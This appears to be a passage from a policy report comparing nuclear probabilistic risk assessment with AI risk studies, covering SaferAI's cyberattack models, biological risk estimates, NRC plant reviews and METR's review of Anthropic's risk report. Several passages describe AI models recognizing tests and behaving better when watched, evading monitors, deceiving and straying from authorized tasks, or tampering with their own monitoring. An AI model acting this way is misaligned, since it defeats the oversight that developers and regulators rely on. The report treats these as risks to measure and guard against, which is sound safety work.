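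Even this weak bound holds only if the tests are independent and representative of real use. Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so the copies tend to fail in the same situations. If testers write ten scenarios and run each 30 times, and the copies always act alike within a scenario, then the developer has ten trials rather than 300 and the bound rises to 26 per cent. Copies vary a little because models choose their words partly at random, so the right figure is probably between 1 and 26 per cent. A record with no failures can't narrow that range, because every run has the same result and the record therefore doesn't show how much copies vary within a scenario.

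The same dependence matters when a developer relies on one model to watch another. Two copies of a model may well both be fooled by the same trick, so the shared fraction could be far above the 5 per cent in the blackout example. A model's abilities are also correlated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts on AI, cybersecurity and risk, points out that a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from detection. Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, and Jackson and colleagues think the assumption "is rarely justified". Replacing it takes much more work as inputs are added, because somebody would have to estimate the correlation for every pair. Five inputs have 10 pairs, and ten inputs have 45.

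Unlike a diesel generator, an AI model can also sometimes tell when it is being tested, and it may behave better when it does. Suppose a model recognizes nine tests in ten and passes those only because it recognizes them. Then only 30 of the 300 results show how it acts when it thinks nobody is checking, and the bound is about 10 per cent. If it recognizes every test, the results give no bound. The developer would need to know which tests the model had recognized, and a model might be able to hide this deliberately.

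Human attackers cause a different problem, because a failure rate is useful only if future demands on a safeguard resemble past ones. Testers may correctly measure that a filter misses one in a thousand of the requests they try. But an attacker who finds a request that gets through will send it again, and perhaps sell it, and the filter will then fail every time someone uses that request.

New versions then make old results out of date. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare the analyst's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. They also note that engineers can estimate the reliability of a power network from its generators, lines and breakers, whereas nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. This may be the most serious of these differences, because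 the blackout calculation relied on estimating a rare failure of the whole from common failures of its parts.

A developer could collect failure data on its equipment and staff by recording how often its monitoring drops out, how long an on-call engineer takes to answer an alarm, and how often the command to pause an agent works in a drill. A few years of logs would yield some of these ordinary failure rates. But an accident sequence that includes such failures will usually also include at least one step that depends on a model's behavior or an attacker's choices.

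### Experts in place of records

SaferAI, a non-profit group that works on AI risk management, has probably gone furthest in filling the gap with expert estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks in which the attackers use AI. Each model estimates a year's damage in dollars from four factors:

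annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

They worked in six steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** The team combined types of attacker, target and method, then dropped combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others, or unlikely to change with AI. The nine that remained range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.
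2. **Break each scenario down.** They split the probability of success into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The attacker has to succeed at every stage.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** They used threat reports, law enforcement figures and case studies, mostly from before criminals used AI much, and one cybersecurity expert reviewed each model.
4. **Choose a measure of AI ability.** From more than 20 sets of test tasks they picked two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.
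5. **Ask how AI changes each factor.** Experts estimated, for instance, an attacker's chance of completing a given stage with an AI that could solve Cybench tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. **Combine the answers.** A computer drew values at random from each expert's ranges, many times over, to produce a range for the annual damage.

The fifth step was the most expensive. One scenario, ransomware against a small company, had ten factors at five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to supply up to 50 estimates, each with a best guess, upper and lower limits, and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed the results and made their estimates again. The team approached 43 experts, and nine accepted. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's own account, reports that the exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. Human experts therefore estimated the effect of AI in only one of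 the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts and asked one real expert to look for implausible answers.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage, in some by bringing in more attackers and in others by making each attack more likely to work. The most useful results concern individual steps of an attack, because they can help a small company with money for only one defence choose which to buy. In the scenario with human experts, attackers without AI had more trouble gaining extra privileges on a computer than moving from one computer to the next. With the best AI available at the time, moving between computers was the harder step.

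Two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top-level states, came out less dangerous with AI. This is partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The rest of the decrease is a statistical artifact. For some factors, the simulated experts replaced a baseline range that had a long upper tail with a narrower, more symmetrical one. Cutting off that tail lowers the average even if nobody believes the typical attack has become less dangerous. Murray and colleagues disclose this, but it is a reason for caution about the eight scenarios that depend on simulated experts.

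The human and simulated experts could be compared directly only on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the humans' by less than 6 per cent on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 per cent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large for the humans as for the simulated experts. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The humans also had lapses. One gave a figure a third the size of the no-AI baseline they had just read, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

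Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and list several pages of limitations. The models hold defences constant while attackers improve, assume that attackers have already got past any safeguards on the AI, and can't cover a type of attack that has never happened. Neither set of tasks tests the ability to deceive people, which is most of phishing. The "state of the art" in the models dates from October 2025, and AI has advanced well beyond it since.

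SaferAI also treats the main factors as independent, which would tend to make damage estimates too low if profitable crimes attract more criminals. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, there are 10 successful attacks a year that each do $1 million of damage. In the other, bigger payouts have attracted more criminals, and there are 100 successful attacks a year that each do $10 million. The average annual damage is $505 million, but multiplying the average number of attacks, 55, by the average of the two damage figures, $5.5 million, gives only about $303 million.

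In PRA for AI, a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors place each risk in a broad band for likelihood and another for severity instead of using exact probabilities. One band might be ten times the next. Assessors work through a checklist of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from what the system can do and backward from possible harms, and write down the evidence and assumptions for every estimate. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

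The checklist is probably the more valuable half, since it makes assessors look at hazards that nobody had thought to test for. Probability bands make uncertainty explicit, but that uncertainty grows when the probabilities of several events are multiplied. If an accident needs four failures and each has a probability between 1 and 10 per cent, the probability of the whole sequence could be anywhere from one in 100 million to one in 10,000. The project's website, PRA for AI, acknowledges that assessors may estimate unprecedented events inconsistently, that the worked examples may influence them, and that new AI systems may soon make an assessment outdated.

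### Biological risk and loss of control

SaferAI has begun to apply its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Luca Righetti of the research organization GovAI has already built a detailed biological model. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), he asks how much more likely an epidemic would become if AI could coach lone attackers. His test is whether AI enables another 10 per cent of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps write attack plans that a panel of experts finds satisfactory.

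The model has six inputs: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti drew on past cases of bioterrorism, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews. He estimates that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent if nobody added new safeguards. His 90 per cent range for the higher figure is 0.15 to 13 per cent.

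Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records then gave their own estimates, typically a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Righetti and his reviewers agree quite well on the ratio, a sixfold or sevenfold increase, but the reviewers had seen his analysis and may have kept their estimates close to his.

The two estimates agree less usefully on the absolute figures. They differ by a factor of two, which is close for a subject this uncertain but enough to change whether the harm counts as severe. Righetti estimates about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion, the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. The reviewers' figures imply about 6,000 extra deaths, or around $50 billion at the same value per death, which is below the threshold.

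That may be why Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, declined to set a number for biological risk. They adapted SaferAI's method to look for minimum thresholds that all AI companies could share, and concluded that the evidence on biology was too thin to support one. They did produce figures for cyberattacks, but they describe their inputs as their own illustrative assumptions. A plant owner knew how many times the grid had failed, whereas even the world's annual losses from cybercrime are uncertain. For those losses, they use a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti of about $500 billion, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and treat it only as a rough guide to scale. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024.

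Loss of control is harder again, and SaferAI's staff say that they are taking a more qualitative approach to it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is an example of what that can look like. It treats a company as a loop in which a controller watches a process, gets feedback and issues commands, and it asks how the loop could break. Applied to staff who are supposed to stop a misbehaving agent, the questions would be roughly these:

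- Could the staff make the wrong decision even though the alarm is accurate?
- Could they make the wrong decision because the alarm is late, false or tampered with?
- Could they give the right command without its ever reaching the agent?
- Could the command arrive and the agent carry on anyway?

An engineer can answer all four questions without any probabilities, and each answer identifies something to repair, but the method doesn't show which repair to make first.

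*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026) takes a more numerical approach. It divides the problem into bad motives, the ability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. It breaks these into 13 features, each with its own test, and combines the results into one score. Across long simulated tasks, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often models pursued harmful goals while avoiding their monitors. That is a strong result for tests that take little effort to run, and the score could help a developer decide which of its models to watch most closely. But the correlation doesn't show how often a model would fail in real use. It could still be 0.84 if every model failed a hundred times more or less often in real use than in the simulations.

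Nobody seems to have checked any of these risk models against real incidents yet. SaferAI calls this check essential but says it has not done it. Jackson and colleagues explain that it is difficult because the catastrophes have not happened and the near misses are poorly documented. Cyberattacks do happen, but sources differ widely on the damage, and the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether an attacker had help from AI. The workshop suggested a more practical approach, which is to check one part of a risk model at a time. In a controlled trial, researchers could give an AI model to some novice hackers and not to others, then compare the difference in their success with the experts' estimate.

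### Is the multiplication worth doing?

SaferAI defends its method mainly by arguing that stating assumptions explicitly lets others correct them. Murray and colleagues hope that published figures will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree", as the reviewers of WASH-1400 could.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* named Fabien suspected that SaferAI would get better estimates by describing a new AI model to cybersecurity experts and asking them for the annual damage. He argued that modelling the plant contributes much more to a nuclear study's estimate, whereas multiplying attackers by attempts by damage adds little and leaves out effects that could outweigh everything else. If an attack turns out to be very profitable, many more people will try it. If losses become severe, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. Experts can allow for these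 effects when they estimate total damage, but not when they answer 50 narrow questions.

SaferAI's staff replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. They also cited research from the 1980s and 1990s which found that people estimate better when they break a question into parts. Fabien thought agreement was a bad reason to ask narrow questions. He wrote that if experts agree on all the narrow facts but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the facts combine, and a formula chosen by the organizers only hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that experts who disagree about a total may have different scenarios in mind, and that narrow questions at least get everyone to discuss the same one.

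Neither side had evidence from a direct comparison. SaferAI's staff accepted that the benefit of narrow questions might disappear once they multiplied the answers together. They also wanted to ask experts for totals and use those to correct the detailed models, but they could not afford the experts' time.

Fabien seems to have the better argument about totals. In the blackout example, the plant's wiring determines how the failures combine. The analyst may be wrong about the 3 per cent, but knows that the pumps need at least one generator. In a cyberattack, the rule for combining the factors is itself a guess, so careful estimates of each factor can still produce a poor total.

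A total doesn't help much in deciding what to repair, though. A hospital can't tell from an expert's estimate of "$2 billion a year" whether to spend on better passwords or on separating its networks. SaferAI can at least trace an increase in risk to particular stages of an attack, and critics can then dispute those stages.

An experiment might settle some of this. SaferAI could choose a type of attack with fairly good records, ask one panel to estimate last year's total damage and another to estimate the separate factors, and see which came closer to the recorded total. The panels would have to exclude anyone who already knew the answer, and gaps in the damage figures would make the result less certain.

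### Uses that survive poor data

Some conclusions don't depend on the unknown inputs. In the sample calculation for a failed monitoring system, giving the automatic pause its own signal cut the estimated frequency 20-fold. The reduction would be the same whether the monitoring failed four times a year or forty, and whether agents misbehaved during one failure in 50 or one in 5,000, because those numbers are in both versions of the calculation and cancel out. In the blackout example, an analyst who had the frequency of grid failures wrong by a factor of ten would still find that a generator of a different design removes 97 per cent of the risk.

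Finding weak points requires even less data. Two safeguards that depend on the same signal are a weakness at any failure rate, and so is a sequence that one person can complete alone. An analyst who draws the tree correctly can find both without estimating any probabilities.

Ranking repairs is somewhat riskier, because errors cancel only within a sequence. Suppose a developer estimates the chance of a theft through a stolen login at 2 per cent a year and through a supplier's software update at 0.5 per cent. If either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true order could easily be the reverse. Jackson and colleagues recommend varying each input across its plausible range to see whether the ranking changes, and building several different models of the same risk. Two models may give very different figures for annual damage but still rank one safeguard above another, which is some reason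 to trust the ranking. If these checks don't support the ranking, it might be best to make both repairs, provided they are cheap.

A ranking can also be wrong because the tree is wrong. An analyst who left out shared causes would have ranked the two kinds of generator equally, and better data on grid failures would not have exposed the mistake. This is a good reason for outsiders to check a study's structure before they argue about its numbers.

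Absolute frequencies are the results most affected. Besides the problems with the inputs, any list of scenarios leaves some out, so a total is more likely to be a minimum than a best estimate. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about current AI risk models. A minimum is enough to show that a danger deserves attention, but a regulator needs an upper limit on the frequency to certify a system as safe.

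Counting years without an accident won't soon give developers a usable failure rate. The rule for tests with no failures also applies to years, so with no events in T years, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 3/T per year. If six developers each went five years without a theft of a frontier model, the bound would be 10 per cent per developer per year. SaferAI gives the NRC's benchmark for core damage as one in 10,000 per reactor-year. To support the same figure for theft, developers would need 30,000 company-years without one and would have to assume that thieves were not improving in the meantime.

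Nuclear plants got around this problem by counting component failures. AI developers could begin to do the same for the parts of their operations that resemble a plant, and a regulator could ask them to log monitoring outages, missed alarms and failed shutdown drills now. For the steps that depend on a model's behaviour or an attacker's ingenuity, an honest study would give a wide range of probabilities, name whoever supplied it, and report how the ranking of repairs changes across that range.

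## Review, repairs and updates after a study is submitted

Each owner sent the results of its finished study to the NRC. With 75 submissions to judge, the NRC's staff checked whether each owner had searched its plant properly, but did not repeat the calculations. They left most decisions about repairs to the owners.

### How the NRC judged a study

Contractors did most of the reading. Taylor (1996), in *Status of the IPE and IPEEE Programs*, a progress report from the NRC's senior staff official to the commissioners, describes a process that ran roughly like this:

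1. A contractor read the submission and wrote a technical report on it.
2. The staff sent the owner any questions, and the contractor took the answers into account.
3. A Senior Review Board, made up of NRC staff and consultants who were experts in PRA, checked the contractor's work.
4. The NRC sent the owner a staff evaluation report, with the contractor's report attached, stating whether the owner had met the intent of the 1988 letter.

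The reviewers checked whether the owner's method could find vulnerabilities, whether the information was complete, and whether the results were reasonable given the plant's design, operation and history. A reviewer might object, for instance, if a plant with two old diesel generators and short-lived batteries reported almost no risk from a station blackout, but would not work out the correct figure. The contractor that reviewed the study for Quad Cities, a two-reactor plant on the Mississippi, described its work to the NRC as a "submittal only" review, meaning that it relied on the owner's documents and answers. In the second round, the staff also "did not attempt to validate or verify the results", according to the NRC's *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program* (2002).

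By March 1996 the staff had completed 45 of the 75 reviews. They concluded that 42 studies met the letter's intent but could not conclude this about the other three, which covered the Dresden, Quad Cities and Zion plants in Illinois. Of the 30 unfinished reviews, ten were on hold until owners answered questions. Several owners had asked for more time because their PRA specialists were too busy.

Dresden's review was especially slow. The plant's owner, Commonwealth Edison, submitted its study on 28 January 1993. Nineteen months later the NRC staff sent questions in *Request for Additional Information on the Dresden, Units 2 and 3* (1994) and asked for a reply within 60 days. The company answered that October. In November 1995, the NRC later recounted, the staff told the company that they "could not reach the conclusion" that it had met the letter's intent. The company sent a modified study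 in June 1996 and discussed it with the staff by telephone the following January. The NRC's letter about the modified study, *Dresden, Units 2 and 3, Modified and Updated Individual Plant Examination* (1997), is dated 2 October 1997, more than four and a half years after the first submission.

Resubmission worked, though. *Status of the Integration Plan for Closure of Severe Accident Issues* (Callan, 1997) reports that all 75 reviews were complete by June 1997, and that the staff had accepted either the original study or a revised one in all but two cases. The exceptions were Crystal River in Florida and Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, whose owners agreed to resubmit. Susquehanna's analysts had left out common-cause failures of the diesel generators, which may have been one of the staff's concerns.

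Commonwealth Edison also redid its studies of Byron and Braidwood after the staff raised concerns. So five of the studies with problems came from one company, and a reviewer who saw them together could suspect a problem with the company's approach as well as with any one plant. Each AI developer would probably use a single approach for everything it runs, so a flaw in that approach would affect the whole study.

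The NRC reviewed a PRA much more closely when the owner wanted to use it to change a requirement. In July 1997 the owner of Comanche Peak in Texas was asking to base its testing programme on its PRA. *Quarterly Status for the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Implementation Plan* (Callan, 1997) reports that NRC staff and contractors spent five days at the plant going through the models, supporting calculations and data. They found that the analysts had missed some ways the plant could avoid an accident, explained too little about their human error figures, and been optimistic about how quickly plant workers could repair equipment. The reviewers thought the owner could correct these problems. They had found them by examining the model itself, which the first round of reviews generally didn't require.

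An AI regulator could use the same distinction. If a developer uses its study to look for weak points, a review of the method may be enough. If the developer cites the study as a reason to release a model or drop a safeguard, somebody should check the calculations too.

### What counted as a vulnerability

The NRC had not defined a vulnerability, so owners wrote their own definitions. According to the NRC's *Individual Plant Examination Program*, the November 1996 draft of its Perspectives report, about 20 per cent of plants used guidelines from an industry body, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council. About 25 per cent compared their results with the NRC's safety goals, and another 25 per cent looked for whatever contributed most to the plant's total. The remaining 30 per cent or so gave no explicit definition.

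The industry guidelines matched the response to the size of the problem. For groups of sequences that end in core damage, they were:

| Frequency per reactor-year | Or share of the plant's total | What the owner should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 50% | Find a cost-effective change to equipment or procedures, preferably one that prevents the starting event |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 20% to 50% | Change procedures or make minor equipment changes |
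| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | – | Make sure that guidance for managing a severe accident covers it |
| Below 1 in a million | – | Nothing specific |

If an owner could not find a suitable change for the top two levels, it could use the measures for lower levels instead. Many owners who used the guidelines counted a weakness as a vulnerability only if it reached the top level. Some also dropped the percentages, reasoning that a large share of a small risk is still small. Others counted a weakness as a vulnerability only if it was worse than at similar plants. The owner of Turkey Point in Florida counted only problems in which it had the highest confidence.

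Suppose a plant has a total core damage frequency of 8 in 100,000, and one group of sequences accounts for 6 in 100,000, or 75 per cent of the total. An owner who judged vulnerabilities by their share of the total would report one. An owner who used only the absolute threshold would not, and neither would an owner who compared the plant with others that had the same weakness.

Only about a fifth of plants clearly reported any vulnerabilities. That figure reflects how "vulnerability" was defined at least as much as the condition of the plants, so it doesn't show that the other plants were safer or that the search mostly failed. The NRC noticed that many of the reported vulnerabilities probably existed at other plants too. If an AI regulator counted "vulnerabilities", developers would have a reason to define the word narrowly. It would do better to ask each developer what it had decided to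 change, and what changes it had considered and rejected.

### More than 500 improvements

Nearly every owner found something to improve, whether or not it called the problem a vulnerability. The NRC counted more than 500 improvements that owners had made, were planning or were considering. About half of those at pressurized-water reactors, and 40 per cent of those at boiling-water reactors, were changes to procedures or training. Most of the rest involved equipment.

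Some fixes were very simple. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin, the doors between the turbine building's basement and rooms with safety equipment opened outwards, and the force of a flood could have burst them, so the owner decided to make them swing the other way. At Hope Creek in New Jersey, a loss of ventilation could overheat the rooms containing electrical distribution equipment, and the plant would eventually lose power. Its owner wrote a procedure for cooling the rooms by other means, which cut the estimated core damage frequency by a factor of about 100.

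Owners did not usually calculate how much an improvement would lower the risk. A few did:

| Plant | Change | Estimated reduction in core damage per 100,000 reactor-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surry | Protection against flooding, and a more realistic analysis of it | 100 |
| Palo Verde | Changes to power supplies | Almost 100 |
| Indian Point 3 | A procedure for opening a roll-up door when ventilation fails | 60 |
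| Farley | Better cooling for the seals on the main coolant pumps | 50 |
| San Onofre | Temperature alarms in rooms with electrical equipment | 6 |
| Dresden | Taking cooling water from a different tank when the usual source overheats | 2 |

The roll-up door is a good example of the programme's value. By the owner's figures, a written instruction to open the door removed six times as much risk as the NRC's benchmark allowed for the entire plant. That benchmark is 10 on this table's scale.

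However, these figures come from models whose results the NRC had not checked, and a model that overstates a problem can also overstate the benefit of fixing it. Part of Surry's reduction came from better analysis, which improves the estimate without making the plant safer. Many of the changes to power supplies also helped owners comply with a separate rule on station blackouts, so those changes weren't due entirely to the examinations. Still, the NRC thought some changes might never have happened without the examinations, which seems likely for the doors at Kewaunee, for example.

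Many improvements were also still only plans when owners submitted their studies. At boiling-water reactors, owners had made about 65 per cent of the equipment changes and 45 per cent of the changes to procedures. At pressurized-water reactors, the figures were 45 and 35 per cent. Callan reports that in October 1997 the staff still planned to check whether owners had done what they said they would, and also planned to audit improvements that owners had already counted in their risk estimates.

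The second round of examinations led to simpler repairs. Teams walking through plants to prepare for earthquakes found missing bolts, corroded supports and loose cabinets, and owners wrote rules for storing ladders and gas cylinders where they couldn't fall on anything important. One owner strengthened the chimneys of two neighboring fossil-fuel units. According to Callan, the owner of Quad Cities estimated that fires would damage the core about once in 200 reactor-years, and took interim measures while it looked for better ones. The first round had excluded fires, so the plant's original study left out the largest risk the owner eventually found.

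AI developers would probably also have faults that an examination could find and they could repair. It might find an alarm that nobody receives at weekends, a former contractor's account that still works, or a shutdown command that only one engineer knows how to use. A regulator should ask for a date for each repair and then send someone to check that it was done. The NRC did not plan such checks until most of the nuclear plant studies were years old.

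### When the NRC could insist

Owners could also reject an improvement. Hope Creek's owner considered connecting the plant's fire-water system to sprays inside the containment, which would have provided another way to cool molten fuel. The company decided against the connection, although it acknowledged that the benefit "could be very important".

To overrule an owner, the NRC usually had to satisfy its backfit rule, section 50.109 of its regulations. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design or procedures that a new or altered regulatory position requires. Under the rule, the NRC can require a backfit only if an analysis shows that it would substantially increase protection for the public and that the increase justifies the cost. The NRC doesn't have to weigh the cost if a plant breaks existing rules or needs the change to be adequately safe. Since the Commission had already decided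 that plants were adequately safe, most fixes for the problems the examinations found had to pass the cost test.

Here is a simplified version of the calculation, with invented figures. Suppose a repair would lower the core damage frequency by 2 in 100,000 per year at a plant with 20 years left to run, and that an accident would do $10 billion of damage. Ignoring discounting, the expected benefit is

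0.00002 × 20 × $10 billion = $4 million.

With an estimated benefit of $4 million, the NRC could justify a $1 million repair but not a $10 million one. If the true reduction is five times larger, the benefit is $20 million and both repairs are worthwhile. If it is five times smaller, the benefit is $800,000 and neither repair is worthwhile.

A rough ranking of risks was enough for an owner deciding on a cheap repair, but the NRC needed absolute figures to order an expensive one, and it had accepted the studies without checking those figures. In October 1997 the NRC staff planned further analysis of plants with any accident sequence expected more than once in 100,000 reactor-years, or with more than a 10 per cent chance that the containment would fail once the core was damaged. They would then consider whether any of those plants had features that justified a backfit.

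An AI regulator bound by the same rule might never be able to order anything. It would have to put a price on slightly reducing the chance of a theft or of an agent going unstopped, and experts disagree about both the chance and the damage, so developers would have good grounds to challenge any figure it chose. But if the regulator's power had no limit, a developer could reasonably fear that any weakness it reported would lead to an expensive order, and might search for weaknesses less carefully.

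One possible compromise is to require a developer to fix any weakness that let one person or one failed component complete an accident sequence, or else publish its reason for not doing so. The regulator could reserve formal orders for weaknesses that broke an existing rule or that the developer had promised to fix but had not. This approach would have changed Hope Creek's decision about the sprays only if the owner's reason was too weak to defend in public. It would also avoid many arguments about the dollar value of a catastrophe.

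### Studies that went out of date

A plant examination described a plant on a particular date, so later changes to the plant could make it out of date. Ginna in New York changed so much that its owner had to redo the study before the NRC had finished reviewing the first version. At FitzPatrick, also in New York, a modification had created a vulnerability. Engineers had removed some control logic from a cooling system, and the owner's analysts found that losing either of two electrical supplies would now disable three of the system's four loops. The study would have missed this vulnerability if the owner had made the change after the examination.

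Many owners kept improving their PRAs after submitting them, and the owner of Watts Bar in Tennessee recalculated its results. But the NRC had asked for one study and had no rule requiring owners to update it or submit a newer one. Headquarters staff had been briefing NRC inspectors on each plant's examination to help them decide what to inspect. Callan reports that by October 1997 the staff had stopped these briefings because many of the studies were out of date. Inspectors could ask an owner for its current PRA, but whether they got it depended on the case.

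The NRC had already stopped using the underlying studies to brief its inspectors when it published the final version of its Perspectives report in December 1997. The repairs were still useful, because a physical change, such as making a door swing the right way, keeps working whatever happens to the calculation behind it.

AI developers change their products much faster than nuclear operators change their plants. The NRC took almost three years to reach its first finding on Dresden. If a regulator took that long over each AI study, a developer that released a model every three months would release 11 more before learning whether its study was adequate. Even during a six-month review, it would release two. The computers, staff and monitoring change less often than the models, but a developer can alter a filter or give its agents new permissions in an afternoon.

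### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The nearest thing in AI to an NRC staff evaluation is a review that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published on 20 October 2026. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend.

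After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the published report would therefore probably have overrated monitoring, one of the main safeguards.

METR's best guess was still that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave less weight than Anthropic did to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher.

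The last criticism would have mattered most to the NRC, whose reviewers could accept a study with a doubtful total as long as its method could find weaknesses. METR accepted the conclusion but doubted the method, and it could only publish its opinion. Under the NRC's procedure, a reviewer with those doubts would presumably have sent Anthropic a list of questions and perhaps asked for a new study, as happened to Commonwealth Edison.

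METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic also won't hold for long, because it depends on what the model can't do. It will no longer apply once a newer model can do those things, whereas a safeguard can keep working when a better model arrives, though it may need strengthening. METR published its review about three months after the date that Anthropic's claim referred to. That is very quick by the NRC's standards, but long enough for an AI developer to have a more capable model ready.

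### When to ask for a new study

The NRC used a fixed deadline. This makes studies easy to compare, because all the companies describe their operations in the same period, and it gives small teams time to prepare. The weakness for AI is that a developer could submit its study in January and begin using a much more capable model in February.

The state laws and the EU Code tie most of their reports to a release instead, so the company has to write about a new model while it can still hold the model back. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had more trouble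 keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

This is decent evidence that a developer will sometimes act on its own bad results, even when that delays a product. It resembles what happened at the plants, where owners chose the standard, did the tests and made most of the repairs without an order. But OpenAI also chose how strict its standards were, and could have changed them. Outsiders can't tell from one shelved model how many others passed narrowly, or what the company would have done if a competitor had been about to overtake it. An independent reviewer would also need to see the results for the models that passed.

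Updating the study only when a model is released would also miss some dangers. A developer may use a model inside the company for months before selling it, and during that time someone could steal it or an agent could tamper with its own monitoring. Important changes can also happen without a new model. If a company connects two alarms to the same signal, as in the example of the failed monitoring system, it introduces a source of common-cause failure.

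Periodic updates, such as New York's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, will eventually cover changes like these. But a company that has to report every three months may copy most of its last report, and a reviewer reading many nearly identical reports may miss an important change.

A combination would probably work best. The developer would do a full study of its computers, staff, filters and monitoring once a year, on the same date as its competitors. Between those dates, it would send a short supplement whenever one of these things happened:

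- It first used a more capable model inside the company.
- It was about to release a model.
- It removed or weakened a safeguard that the study had counted on.
- It gave its agents access to a new kind of system.

Each supplement would list only the accident sequences that the change affected, and say whether the earlier conclusions still held. If the annual study had relied on a model being unable to do something, the developer would have to test that again first. Reviewers could then read a few pages in a week or two and save their longer questions for the full study. The developer would need to keep its event trees up to date to know which sequences had changed, and doing so is useful in itself. Some companies might split a large change into small ones to avoid a supplement, so the annual study should list every change since the last one.

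Inspectors should also be able to see the developer's current working version of the study at any time. The NRC's experience suggests that the original order requiring the study has to grant this access.

### Who could review the studies

A reviewer of AI risk studies would need the legal power to demand answers, access to confidential material, staff who understand the systems, and enough independence to publish an unwelcome result. No existing candidate for this role is strong in all four areas.

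| | Legal power | Access | Skill | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State agencies | Can require the documents listed in their laws | Mostly what developers send | Probably limited at first | High |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate models and restrict them | Documents, and models where necessary | Growing, and it can appoint experts | High |
| Government institutes | Usually little or none | By agreement with developers | High | Fairly high |
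| Private evaluators | None of their own | By agreement or contract | High at the best ones | Depends on who pays and who controls access |

The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer for information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and in serious cases restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. These powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence of how the Commission will use them. It may also find it harder to inspect a computing centre in Texas than one in Ireland.

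The American states have less capacity to review these studies. California's assessments go to its Office of Emergency Services, which has no particular experience with AI. New York is setting up a specialist office, but it will compete for staff with companies that can pay far more. Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute already employ people who can test frontier models. But they have mostly worked with developers by agreement, and an institute that needs a company's permission for its next test may hesitate to embarrass it.

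Private evaluators have the same problem, but worse. METR strongly criticized Anthropic's report, which shows that an evaluator can be frank about a company whose confidential material it has seen. But Anthropic could refuse it access next time. Illinois's compulsory audits should solve the access problem, but developers choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who asks hard questions may get fewer clients.

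The NRC divided up the work of review. It hired contractors for their expertise, had the Senior Review Board check their reports, and issued the finding under its own name. The plant's owner had to answer the agency's questions, including any that contractors wrote. An AI regulator could do the same with evaluators like METR. It could choose them, pay them from a fee on all developers, give them the right to see the full study, and publish their reports with its own decision. It would still need a few experts of its own, because otherwise it couldn't follow the evaluators' arguments and would have to accept their conclusions unchecked.

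Budget cuts can also delay reviews that depend on public money. Taylor reports that cuts forced the NRC to rethink its reviews of the external-events studies. The NRC issued the first of those evaluations, for Diablo Canyon in California, on 4 December 1997 (NRC 1998), almost six and a half years after asking for the studies. A fee that rises with the number of models under review would protect an AI regulator from some of these delays.

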